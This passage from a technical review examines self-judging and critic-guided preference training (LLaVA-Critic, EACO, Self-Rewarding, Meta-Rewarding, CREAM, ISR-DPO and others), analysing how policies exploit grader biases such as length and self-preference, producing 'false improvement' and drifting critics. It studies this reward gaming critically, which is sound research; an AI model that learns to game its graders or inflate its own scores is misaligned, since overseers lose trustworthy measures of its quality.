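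A better critic did not clearly produce a better policy here. The critic with the smaller training set correlates with GPT-4o about twice as strongly as the untrained model does, and it agrees with people more often. But the policy trained with it scored slightly lower on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and LLaVA-Wilder than the policy trained with the untrained critic. Differences of half a point could easily be noise, and the table has no error bars. Still, if better judgment were the main source of the gains, doubling the correlation should have made a clearer difference.

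There are at least two explanations. The loop adds up 20 comparisons and keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so even a weak critic may rank a fairly good answer above a fairly bad one. Alternatively, all the critics may push the policy toward a style that GPT graders score highly, such as fuller and more detailed answers. Answer length would help distinguish these explanations, but the main results don't include it. A control that trains on randomly chosen pairs, discussed later, is a more direct test.

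On MMHal-Bench at 7B, the human-preference reward model did best, with 4.01 against 3.91. LLaVA-RLHF produced both that reward model and the benchmark, so both may reflect the same idea of what counts as hallucination. At 72B the order reversed, with 3.67 against 3.77. I wouldn't conclude much from either gap.

The LLaVA-Critic project page presents the critic's overall advantage over human-trained feedback as a promising path to learning from "superhuman feedback". The evidence for that is thin because it compares the critic with only one older reward model, and GPT models graded the comparison even though the critic was trained to imitate GPT-4o.

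The comparison with GPT-4V is another reason for caution, because these benchmarks evidently don't measure one common ability. The trained 7B policy scored higher than GPT-4V on LLaVA-in-the-Wild (100.3 to 98.0), LiveBench (84.5 to 73.7) and MMHal-Bench (3.91 to 3.83), but remained far behind on LLaVA-Wilder (71.6 to 81.0) and WildVision-Bench (67.3 to 79.8). The 7B model was already ahead on LiveBench before the loop.

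### Whether the policy had gone too far

The project page describes the improvement as progressive, but the main results cover only the checkpoint after the third round, so they can't show whether, for example, a bias toward length grew faster than quality.

Xiong and colleagues ran a further experiment that partly answers this question. They took the finished 7B policy, sampled five new answers to each test question, and had LLaVA-Critic choose the best. The score rose from 100.3 to 102.0 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and from 71.6 to 74.8 on LLaVA-Wilder. If the policy had passed the peak of the over-optimization curve on these tests, more selection by the same critic should have lowered the scores. After three rounds, then, the answers the critic preferred still tended to score higher with the GPT graders. The experiment can't detect a bias that the critic and the graders share, because choosing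 answers that fit the bias would also raise the scores.

### The overlap between the critic's training and the tests

Such a shared bias is a real possibility because the critic that guided the policy's training had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's scores under the grading prompts of several benchmarks. Four of those benchmarks (LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision-Bench and MMHal-Bench) are among the six later used to evaluate the policy, and GPT models again do the grading.

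The overlap is in how answers are judged, so it doesn't give the model the answers themselves, such as the number of train cars in a picture. GPT-4o's preferences aren't arbitrary either, since it agrees with people on about 73% of the WildVision pairs. But the overlap means the grading isn't independent. A higher score could mean that an answer is more accurate or that it is closer to what GPT-4o prefers, and the grading can't distinguish the two.

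The gains are not concentrated on the four overlapping tests, as we would expect if imitating those marking schemes produced most of the improvement. The 7B policy gained 7.4 points on LiveBench, which is not among the seven benchmarks with familiar prompts, and this is in the same range as its gains on the others. The untrained critic and the human-preference reward model also produced most of the improvement, though neither had trained on this set of GPT-4o scores.

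The overlap can therefore explain LLaVA-Critic's small lead over the other two critics better than it can explain the whole gain. That lead is the evidence for training a special critic, so the overlap casts more doubt on the value of training one than on the usefulness of the loop.

The other critics don't settle whether the answers became more accurate, because GPT models graded their policies too.

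### Scores that a fixed rule can check

Xiong and colleagues also applied LLaVA-Critic to an older, weaker policy, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, and this time included tests with short, checkable answers. MME uses yes-or-no questions, and MMBench and MMStar are multiple-choice.

| Test | Grading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | Model | 63.4 | 73.5 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | Model | 54.2 | 57.2 |
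| WildVision-Bench | Model | 20.4 | 29.2 |
| LiveBench | Model | 45.6 | 50.0 |
| MMHal-Bench | Model | 1.94 | 2.07 |
| MM-Vet | Model | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| MME perception | Rule | 1510.7 | 1500.4 |
| MME cognition | Rule | 348.2 | 350.7 |
| MMBench | Rule | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| MMStar | Rule | 33.3 | 34.2 |

The rule-scored results barely change, with two rising slightly and two falling. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that the training preserved the model's general abilities. That is a fair reading, and preserving them matters, since one rival method in the same comparison lost almost 150 points on MME perception. But these results are not evidence that the training improved the policy's visual perception.

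The MM-Vet score rose by only 1.1 points, even though a GPT model grades the test and the critic's training had included its grading prompts. MM-Vet's grader checks each response against a reference answer. The large gains came on tests of open-ended conversation, where style can affect the score most. The size of the gain may therefore depend more on whether a test has a definite right answer than on whether a model or a rule grades it.

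Preference training might have reduced invented details in long descriptions even though scores on short questions stayed flat, because a model can correctly answer that a bench is absent and still put one in a caption. CHAIR, reported together with coverage and caption length, would test this more directly. The experiment also used three passes of DPO over the data rather than three rounds with new answers, so it provides little evidence about the effect of repeated rounds.

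### EACO: a cheaper loop with a length penalty

EACO uses the same basic idea with a different critic and different tests. Wang and colleagues trained their critic on GPT-4V's ratings of answers to 51,000 image instructions. Each rating covered helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. They kept answers with large differences in score, which left about 137,000 examples.

The policy then described 5,000 unlabelled photographs, and the critic scored each description on its own for relevance, coverage, basic elements, clarity and quality. Scoring five answers this way takes five calls to the critic, whereas LLaVA-Critic's comparisons take 20. The main version runs one round of DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning, and takes about 2.6 GPU-hours in total for the 7B model. Wang and colleagues checked that the critic's training images did not overlap with the policy's.

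In one LLaVA-Critic example, two captions describe three elephants in an enclosure. The preferred caption, which distinguishes an adult, a juvenile and a baby and mentions a statue, scores 25 out of 25. The rejected caption scores 18, losing points for omitting such details and for speculating about the weather. The preferred caption is longer in both this example and the paper's other one. Two examples can't establish a length bias, but awarding points for coverage could easily produce one.

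Wang and colleagues were concerned about verbosity and added two terms to the DPO loss. One is meant to reinforce the better answer and the other to discourage long ones. In the notation used earlier, their published loss is the average of −log σ(z), with

$$z = \beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)] - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)$$

where |y| is the length of an answer and α sets the strength of both terms.

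The signs look wrong. If the aim is to maximise the critic's reward minus α for each unit of length, the DPO derivation gives a plus sign in front of the length difference. When the better answer is longer, the length term then accounts for part of the critic's preference, so training on the pair changes the policy less.

For example, before the first update, an ordinary pair has a weight of 0.5, ignoring the other new term. If the better answer is longer and the length term is 0.5 in size, the weight is 0.38 with a plus sign but 0.62 with the printed minus sign, so the penalty as printed would encourage long answers. The term for reinforcing the better answer has the same problem if α is positive. This may be a misprint that isn't in the code. The main ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, don't isolate the penalty, so its effect is unknown either way.

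EACO's evaluation relies mostly on short answers that a rule can check, so it complements LLaVA-Critic's. POPE, AMBER and HallusionBench all test hallucination.

| Policy | MME perception | MME cognition | POPE | AMBER | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 1512.3 | 308.9 | 87.3 | 74.8 | 29.1 |
| With itself as critic | 1506.2 | 319.6 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 30.6 |
| EACO | 1532.8 | 376.4 | 86.7 | 80.6 | 48.2 |

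Four of the five scores rise under EACO, while POPE falls slightly. The HallusionBench score rises from 29.1 to 48.2, so the share of wrong answers falls from 70.9% to 51.8%, a reduction of about 27%. Wang and colleagues report a 65.6% reduction in hallucinations, but that figure is the relative rise in the score.

It isn't clear that the critic caused the gains. STIC, a rival method that uses no critic, reached 48.0 on HallusionBench, and EACO's supervised stage follows STIC's. The main ablations don't include a version of EACO without that stage. The gains were also smaller for the strongest starting model, MiniCPM-V-8B, which went from 58.7 to 60.3.

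In LLaVA-Critic, an untrained critic captured most of the improvement on model-graded conversation tests. In the row where the model is its own critic, also untrained, it achieved little on short-answer tests and lost almost two points on POPE. The policies and training recipes differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the suspicion that an untrained critic mainly improves how answers read.

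Wang and colleagues also ran EACO for three rounds and reported the average score on seven benchmarks after each round, which LLaVA-Critic's main results don't include. The average rose from 61.1 to 66.3, 66.7 and then 66.9, so 90% of the gain came in the first round. Adding data within a single round helped even less than the later rounds did. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 samples added 0.2 points, and going to 15,000 added less than 0.1.

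The curve shows no sign of collapse within three rounds, but the benefit of the critic's preferences doesn't seem to compound at full strength, since the second round added less than a tenth of what the first did. One reason may be that the policy's five answers become more alike, leaving the critic less to choose from. The average could also hide a growing bias, such as one toward longer or more confident answers, because style needn't affect a yes-or-no answer.

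### LLaVA-Critic-R1: putting the critic and the policy in one model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, reused the critic's training data for reinforcement learning. They took the 40,000 examples that compare two answers and removed GPT's written reasons, so that the model would have to work out its own. They then trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to pick the better answer. Matching the label made up 90% of the reward, and using the required format made up the other 10%.

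The resulting critic also became better at answering questions, with its average over a broad set of visual tests rising from 54.3 to 57.4. Two of those tests measure judging, but the gain is still about three points without them. Most of the tests have definite answers, so GPT's preferences are a less likely explanation for this gain than for LLaVA-Critic's conversation scores.

Wang and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of learning to judge from that of learning to reason before answering. Rewarding only the format produced a small part of the full gain, bringing the average to 54.7. On perception and general questions, the format-only model fell from 58.6 to 57.4, while the full critic rose to 60.7. Learning to judge which of two answers fits an image apparently also improved the model's own perception of images.

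The model then judged its own answers without further training. It wrote 128 answers to each question and compared them in a knockout tournament until one remained.

| Method of choosing | MathVista | MathVision | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 74.0 | 30.6 | 55.2 |
| Most common of 128 | 76.4 | 32.9 | 60.0 |
| Base model as critic | 77.1 | 34.7 | 61.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 as its own critic | 78.9 | 44.1 | 66.4 |
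| Any of the 128 correct | 94.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 |

Selecting answers by the model's own judgment beat both a majority vote and the untrained base model. On MathVision the improvement was 13.5 points, only a fifth of the gap to an ideal selector that always finds a correct answer when one exists. The ideal selector's score in the last row is inflated, because 128 attempts at a multiple-choice question will usually include a lucky guess. Even so, the model often chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available. Wang and colleagues note that the standard tests of judging do not capture this weakness.

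LLaVA-Critic-R1 trains on fixed labels and never on its own verdicts, so it is not an iterative loop. But its training curve shows that judging and answering can stop improving together. Both improved for about 200 steps. After that, the judging score fluctuated, while the answering score peaked around step 350 and then declined. Wang and colleagues suggest overfitting as one possible cause.

Training in the other direction weakened the critic more clearly. Further training of LLaVA-Critic-R1 on 70,000 ordinary visual problems lowered its average on the two judging tests from 68.1 to 62.9, while its answering average barely changed, from 56.4 to 56.5. A frozen critic would have stayed at 68.1. When the policy and critic share weights, the model can get worse at judging while its answers look as good as before. A self-judging loop would then use the weaker judge to choose its next training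 pairs.

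## Self-rewarding language models: a critic that changes with the policy

Training LLaVA-Critic-R1 on ordinary problems made it a worse judge. But self-judging was originally proposed in the hope that a model that gets better at following instructions will also get better at grading answers, because grading is itself an instruction to follow. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* on Llama 2 70B, a text model from Meta, before other researchers applied the idea to images. They argued that a frozen critic limits what the policy can learn, while a policy that acts as its own critic can get better at judging as it trains.

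### One model writes and grades

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on two small datasets built from human data in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. One had 3,200 instructions with good answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of grading answers. A model wrote the evaluations in the grading examples, and the team kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

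In each round, a separate fixed model writes new prompts and the policy writes four answers to each. The policy then grades each of its own answers three times, giving up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair, and DPO on these pairs produces the next model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The paper counts the supervised stage as "iteration 1", so its three iterations include two rounds of DPO.

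None of the five points is awarded explicitly for correctness. Accuracy can affect the score only indirectly, for example through the criterion of "expert knowledge". The criteria do include being concise and leaving out extraneous information.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructions only | – | – | 65.1% |
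| Trained on both sets | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After round 1 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After round 2 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments of answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. The last column is the share of answer pairs that the model's scores ranked the same way people did.

The win rate doubled while the answers became 2.3 times as long, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4's bias toward longer answers, a possibility Yuan and colleagues raise. They also judged answers to 50 prompts blind, and the later models again did better against the baseline. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small and the researchers were judging their own models.

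Scores on rule-scored tests, however, fell slightly or stayed the same. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school maths. It stayed at 69% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Yuan and colleagues say performance was roughly maintained and note that the training prompts had little to do with these tests. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

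The most important claim is that the critic improved. Its agreement with people rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came from the human-ranked grading examples and only 3.0 from the self-rewarding loop. The test set probably covers about 190 prompts and 500 pairs, which gives each agreement rate a standard error of nearly two points. People also wrote the answers in the test set, whereas the loop depends on the critic's ability to rank the policy's own answers.

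Yuan and colleagues also used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round, so an outside critic had some influence throughout.

### A rising win rate with a falling one inside it

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reran the method on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and also reported a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for the grader's preference for long answers.

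| After round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.14% | 23.52% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.09% | 26.74% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.20% | 24.82% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.44% | 24.01% | 2,871 |

The length-controlled win rate rose in the first round, then lost most of that gain over the next two, even though the raw win rate rose in every round. Zhou and colleagues call this a possible "false improvement", which seems right to me.

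It is less clear that the critic's own length bias grew. Answers lengthened by 367, 530 and 425 characters in successive rounds, and a constant bonus for length could produce this pattern. In the original experiment, the increase rose from 460 characters in the first round to 1,000 in the second, but the second round also had 75% more training pairs. To distinguish a growing bias from a constant one, the critic would have to grade the same set of short and long answers after each round.

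### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, addresses both the length problem and the weak improvement in judging. Training starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The policy writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one 11 times.

Its length control treats answers with similar scores as equally good. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets how wide a band of scores counts as similar. Suppose the best answer scores 5, the worst scores 3, and ρ is 0.4. The preferred answer is then the shortest one scoring at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 3.8. When ρ is 0, the choice depends only on the scores.

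The model also takes on a third role, the meta-judge, in which it compares its own verdicts. For each prompt, the team selects the answer whose 11 verdicts vary most in score and has the model compare those verdicts in pairs, in both orders. The wins and losses give each verdict an Elo rating, as in chess. The highest- and lowest-rated verdicts form a preference pair, so DPO trains the model to grade as well as to answer. Only the first two of the four rounds included these grading pairs.

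| After round | Plain loop: length-controlled win rate | Plain loop: agreement with people | Meta-Rewarding: length-controlled win rate | Meta-Rewarding: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.47% | 63.20% | 25.47% | 63.20% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 63.04% | 27.85% | 57.73% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 64.14% | 32.66% | 66.64% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 60.23% | 35.45% | 63.35% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 61.48% | 39.44% | 62.96% |

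Length control kept Meta-Rewarding's answers between 1,949 and 2,064 characters, and turning it off in the last round gave 2,212 instead of 2,003. But the team had to raise ρ by hand, from 0 in the first round to 0.32 and finally 0.4. A self-judging loop doesn't always produce ever longer answers, since the plain loop kept its length steady for three rounds with ρ at 0, though a filter on very long answers helped and early stopping may have too.

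The critic's agreement with people ended no higher than it started in either loop, even though GPT-4 scored the policy's answers much higher. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, reported that the critic's ability rose. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the late decline in agreement to a growing difference between the policy's answers and the human-written ones in the test.

On 170 pairs of answers from the starting model, the critic's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51.5% to 57.4% over four rounds of Meta-Rewarding. This test is closer to what the critic does in the loop, but chance agreement is 50% and each figure has a standard error of about four points.

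The meta-judge changed far more. Before training, it preferred the verdict with the higher score in 63% of comparisons, and after one round it did so in 98% (a rise from 0.5 to 3.7 in log-odds). It also favoured the first verdict more often, with the rate rising from 44% to 68%. The critic became more generous too. Its mean score for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds, and better answers can't explain the rise because that model hadn't changed.

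This is the best evidence here that a self-judging loop can amplify a bias through shared weights. The training data contained pairs of answers and pairs of verdicts, but no examples of meta-judging. The meta-judge changed because training the other two roles changed the weights it shared with them. A frozen meta-judge would have kept the same preferences, but it would still have had different verdicts to compare, which may account for part of the jump.

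The harm to the policy is harder to establish. Raising every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but scores crowded near the five-point ceiling leave less room to distinguish good answers from slightly better ones. The team reports this effect and says position bias in the meta-judge prevented further gains in the third round. The win rate nevertheless kept rising after training on verdicts stopped.

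### CREAM: gains that fade and then reverse

Tests with definite answers show a sharper failure. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran self-rewarding loops on versions of Llama 3 and Llama 2 with roughly 7 billion parameters and measured exact-match accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions.

The grading-prompt method failed immediately at this size. Llama 3's average accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.62% after one round and 77.17% after two. Wang and colleagues therefore used a critic that needs no prompt. It scores an answer by how much training has already raised its probability:

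$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial model, so the score is the shift $s(y)$ from the DPO loss. In the first round, the score reflects supervised training on about 3,400 human-written examples. Because the critic is defined in terms of the policy, in later rounds the score also reflects the preferences that the policy learned from the critic in earlier rounds.

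The compounding formula shows how strong that feedback could be. If the reward is β times the shift s and the reference is reset each round, the next optimum multiplies each probability by exp(s), so every difference in shift between two answers doubles each round. The differences would stay the same if the original model were the reference. In practice, DPO ignores how close a verdict was, so even a tiny difference can push the policy further under either reference.

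| After round | Plain loop | CREAM | CREAM: agreement with the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24% | 80.24% | – |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% | 0.73 or 0.39 |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% | 0.81 |

*Average accuracy of Llama 3 on the five tests.*

The plain loop gained less than a point in its first round, then lost 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points in successive rounds. The weaker Llama 2 fell from 49.35% to 40.08% in two rounds, and a 13-billion-parameter version fell from 55.41% to 49.33%, but a version of Llama 3 without chat training ended its second round a point higher than it started.

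Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is accumulated bias in the rewards. When two answers are equally good, the critic still has to pick one, and DPO treats that choice as certain. The model trained on these choices becomes the next critic, so the bias can carry over into later choices.

The accelerating losses fit this account, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Wang and colleagues don't track a specific bias, such as length bias, from round to round. Arbitrary choices between equal answers are also closer to random error than to critic bias, unless they lean the same way across many prompts. An outside critic with access to the correct answers raised Llama 2 to 59.35%, which shows that better labels prevent the decline. Testing whether feedback makes bad labels worse would require comparing this loop with one whose critic is equally bad but frozen, as a later experiment does.

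### How CREAM uses agreement

CREAM has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same five answers. It compares the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of answer pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose the current model ranks the train captions A, B, C, D, E and the previous one ranked them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten possible pairs, eight keep their order and two reverse, so τ is 0.6. CREAM converts this to a weight C = (τ + 1)/2, or 0.8, which is simply the share of pairs on which the rankings agree. It averages C over all prompts and trains on

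$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

The second term uses the same pair with its labels swapped. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. In CREAM, the push is proportional to C − σ(z), where z is β times the difference in shift, so it stops once σ(z) reaches C. Each round therefore has a finite target even when the labels never contradict one another.

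The average treats all prompts alike, so the method doesn't single out doubtful pairs. Wang and colleagues tried a separate weight for each prompt, but it scored 82.24% after two rounds, against 83.37% for the average. They suggest that averaging over the whole dataset gives a less noisy estimate of uncertainty.

A comparison with a constant, hand-chosen weight helps show how much the agreement signal contributes. For Llama 2 after two rounds, the plain loop scored 40.08%, the constant weight 49.95% and CREAM 50.51%. Almost all of the improvement over the plain loop came from making the labels less certain rather than from measuring agreement. For Llama 3, the corresponding scores were 80.71%, 81.29% and 83.37%, and the measured weight accounted for most of the improvement.

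The paper gives two values for the first comparison between rounds, 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another. The lower value would be odd as a training weight because, below 0.5, the swapped labels count for more than the originals, so training would push the policy toward the answer that the critic ranked last. Wang and colleagues call 0.39 acceptable and say it won't lead to heavy reliance on reversed preferences. But if training did use it, the policy improved in a round whose labels were mostly reversed, and it would be hard to attribute that gain to the critic's judgment.

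### What agreement can and cannot detect

Agreement between rounds is a reasonable test for unstable judgments. If a critic has no real basis for preferring one answer, small changes in its weights will often flip its choice. When agreement (C) is low, training relies less on the labels.

The same test does not detect a stable bias. A critic that ranks answers purely by length will produce the same ranking in both rounds, so τ = 1 and every label gets full weight. A growing bias can also raise the agreement. If two successive critics each pick the longer of two answers with probability p, independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when p is 0.525, 82% when p is 0.9 and 96% when p is 0.98. A rising C could therefore mean that the critic has become more reliable or more biased.

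Successive models' judgments aren't independent, since each model learned from labels its predecessor supplied. In CREAM's run, agreement rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.89, in the round when accuracy began to fall, so it didn't reveal the small drop in accuracy.

A critic from outside the loop is more likely to expose a stable bias, as long as it doesn't share that bias. Wang and colleagues tried this for one round, using an outside critic to calculate the agreement. Llama 2's average was 50.2%, compared with 48.8% when the model checked itself. Llama 3's average was nearly the same either way, at 81.6% with the outside critic and 81.7% when the model checked itself.

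Zhou and colleagues look for disagreement inside a single model instead. A self-judging model trained by DPO can judge answers in two ways, through the verdict it writes under a grading prompt or through the shift in probability that CREAM uses. In a plain loop on Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the grading prompt was right only about half the time for this model and 60% of the time for its Instruct version.

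Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR) adds a loss that trains the two critics to agree when at least one is confident, then applies DPO only to the pairs on which they agree. Over three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while the plain loop's rose from 10.7% to 12.6% and then fell back to 10.7%. On the Instruct model, SCIR reached 35.0%. A GPT-4 model graded the answers. Scores on maths and general knowledge hardly changed.

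Agreement between the critics is informative here, because their shared verdicts were more accurate on RewardBench than those of either critic alone. But the critics can also share a preference for long answers. Zhou and colleagues evidently expected this, since they subtract a length penalty from the critic's scores in later rounds. Even so, Mistral-7B's answers grew from 953 to 1,941 characters. In the last round, removing either of SCIR's two main components reduced the 6.4-point gain by a little over two points, so much of that improvement didn't depend on either one alone.

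### When the two answers become too similar

A loop can also stall because its preference pairs stop being informative. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the plain method on Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

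This matters because the DPO gradient contains the difference between a term that raises the probability of the better answer and one that lowers the probability of the worse. The paper proves that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. As that distance shrinks, the two terms cancel and the policy stops learning. This explains a plateau, but not the 12-point fall in CREAM's plain loop, because a vanishing gradient leaves the policy unchanged.

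The proposed remedy keeps the preferred and rejected answers distinct by drawing them from different models. The rejected answer usually comes from the initial model, and the preferred one often comes from a temporary model trained one step ahead. After two such rounds, Llama-3.1-8B won 29.44% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for the plain method using about the same amount of compute.

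I think this remedy carries a risk, because any habit that distinguishes the new model from the old one will appear mostly in the preferred answers, whether or not it improves them. In a similar setup in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, preferring the latest model's answers to the initial model's often amplified a planted trait.

### Self-preference and familiar text

Self-preference could make a self-judging critic drift in a particular direction. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measures this bias as how often the critic picks its own answer when people preferred it, minus how often it picks the other answer when people preferred that one. An unbiased critic would agree with people equally often in both cases and score zero.

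They applied this to eight models, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they didn't. The difference gives it a bias score of 0.52. Most of the other models had scores much closer to zero, and three slightly undervalued their own answers.

The GPT-4 figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so careless votes would make up a larger share of the rare cases where people preferred the other model's answer. A critic with excellent judgment would disagree with those careless votes and look biased.

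Other work also suggests that earlier estimates were too high. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic judges its own wrong answers more favorably than another model's. Only 51% of the examples behind earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured effect.

The bias, where it exists, has two main explanations. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that self-preference rises with a model's ability to recognise its own text, and that fine-tuning can change both. Wataoka and colleagues point instead to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Most of the critics they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, by about the same amount whether or not the critic had written the answer.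 *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines two related factors, response style and post-training data.

The perplexity explanation matters most for a self-judging loop, where one model writes all the answers but some are more familiar to it than others. If DPO makes a certain style more probable, that style becomes more familiar to the critic, which may then score it higher in the next round. This would produce the growing bonus in the earlier caption example. Fu and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the self-reward depends only on familiarity.

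None of these studies tracks self-preference over training rounds, so this loop remains a hypothesis. Wataoka and colleagues compared answers from many different models, whereas five answers from one policy probably vary much less in perplexity. Researchers could test the hypothesis by having the critic grade the same outside answers after every round and checking whether perplexity increasingly influences the scores.

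The disagreement Zhou and colleagues measured is indirect evidence against a strong effect, at least in Mistral-7B. If the grading prompt favored whatever training had made more probable, its verdicts should match the shift in probability much more than half the time. On pairs the model had just trained on, they matched 50.0% of the time after the first round and 51.7% after the third. Feedback would produce an increase, but this one is very small. Mistral-7B was also barely better than chance at grading, so a more capable critic could behave differently.

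## Self-judging and multi-round training with images and video

A vision-language model can grade its own answers without making much use of the image. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, argue that these models favour what they learned from text over what the image shows, both when they write answers and when they rank them. The critic that preferred an invented park name to an honest "not visible" made this kind of error. A frozen critic such as LLaVA-Critic can make it too, but in a self-judging loop, training on such judgments also changes the next round's critic.

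### ISR-DPO: eight rounds of self-judging on video

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ISR-DPO*, ran a self-judging loop on a 7-billion-parameter video model for nine iterations, three times as many as in the original self-rewarding experiment. The first iteration used existing preference labels, so the ninth model had gone through eight rounds of self-judging. In each of these rounds, the model wrote two answers to each of the same 17,000 video questions, picked the one it judged better and trained on that choice.

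Ahn and colleagues illustrate drift with a question about why a video recommends lip gloss over lipstick. The first model answered in one sentence that lip gloss is easier to apply and less messy. The ninth took five sentences and added remarks about lip balm in a tube and "on-the-go touch-ups". They call this verbosity hallucination. The ninth model's answer was padded, but it was also more accurate on the main point. The reference answer cites on-screen text saying that lip gloss is easier to touch up, and only the ninth model quoted that text.

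Another of their examples is clearly worse. When asked the weight of a discus, the model trained by plain self-judging gave 5, 5.5 and 6 kg and attributed the figures to text in the video, which actually said 1.5 kg.

ISR-DPO has the model describe the video before judging, to make the critic attend to it. In each round, the model revises the previous round's description with the video as input again, and the critic then receives the new description along with the question and the two answers. The description comes from the same weights as the answers, so it can contain the same invented details. In one published case, the first model described Betta fish and the fifth described goldfish in the same video, so at least one description was wrong.

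| Benchmark | Before self-judging | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 8 rounds, no description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet-QA | 75.6 | 81.6 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| VIDAL-QA | 70.1 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 76.7 |
| WebVid-QA | 80.7 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| MSVD-QA | 74.3 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 68.2 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 73.4 |
| TGIF-QA | 73.6 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 77.1 |
| SSV2-QA | 48.9 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 54.3 |
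| **Mean** | 70.2 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 75.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

Self-judging without the description still produced 5.4 of the 6.8 points gained in average accuracy. The plain loop's accuracy didn't collapse even though its answers grew longer and less relevant, so accuracy may not reflect that decline. The benchmarks also score each answer's quality, and those scores barely moved. On TGIF-QA, accuracy rose by 5.0 points while the average quality score went from 3.10 to 3.12. This may be because a longer answer is more likely to contain the right statement, but its padding holds the quality score down. Ahn and colleagues don't say what graded the answers.

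The critic's choices are better evidence for the fix. With the description, the preferred answers were shorter, and their length relative to the rejected answers also fell. On 100 questions, the critic with the description agreed with human annotators 75% of the time, compared with 59% for plain self-judging. Each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The annotators were told to mark down needless sentences, so some of the difference may reflect a weaker length bias rather than closer attention to the video.

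The gain in accuracy depended on how the model produced the description. Writing a new one from scratch each round gave a mean accuracy of 75.8%, barely above the 75.6% with no description. Reusing the first round's description throughout gave 76.2%, and revising it each round gave 77.0%. This suggests that later models were not much better at describing the videos, since their new descriptions led to lower accuracy than the first round's.

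### CSR: adding a similarity score

Zhou, Fan and colleagues took a different route with Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR). They kept the model's own score but added one from CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in a common vector space, with matching pairs close together. The reward for a sentence s is

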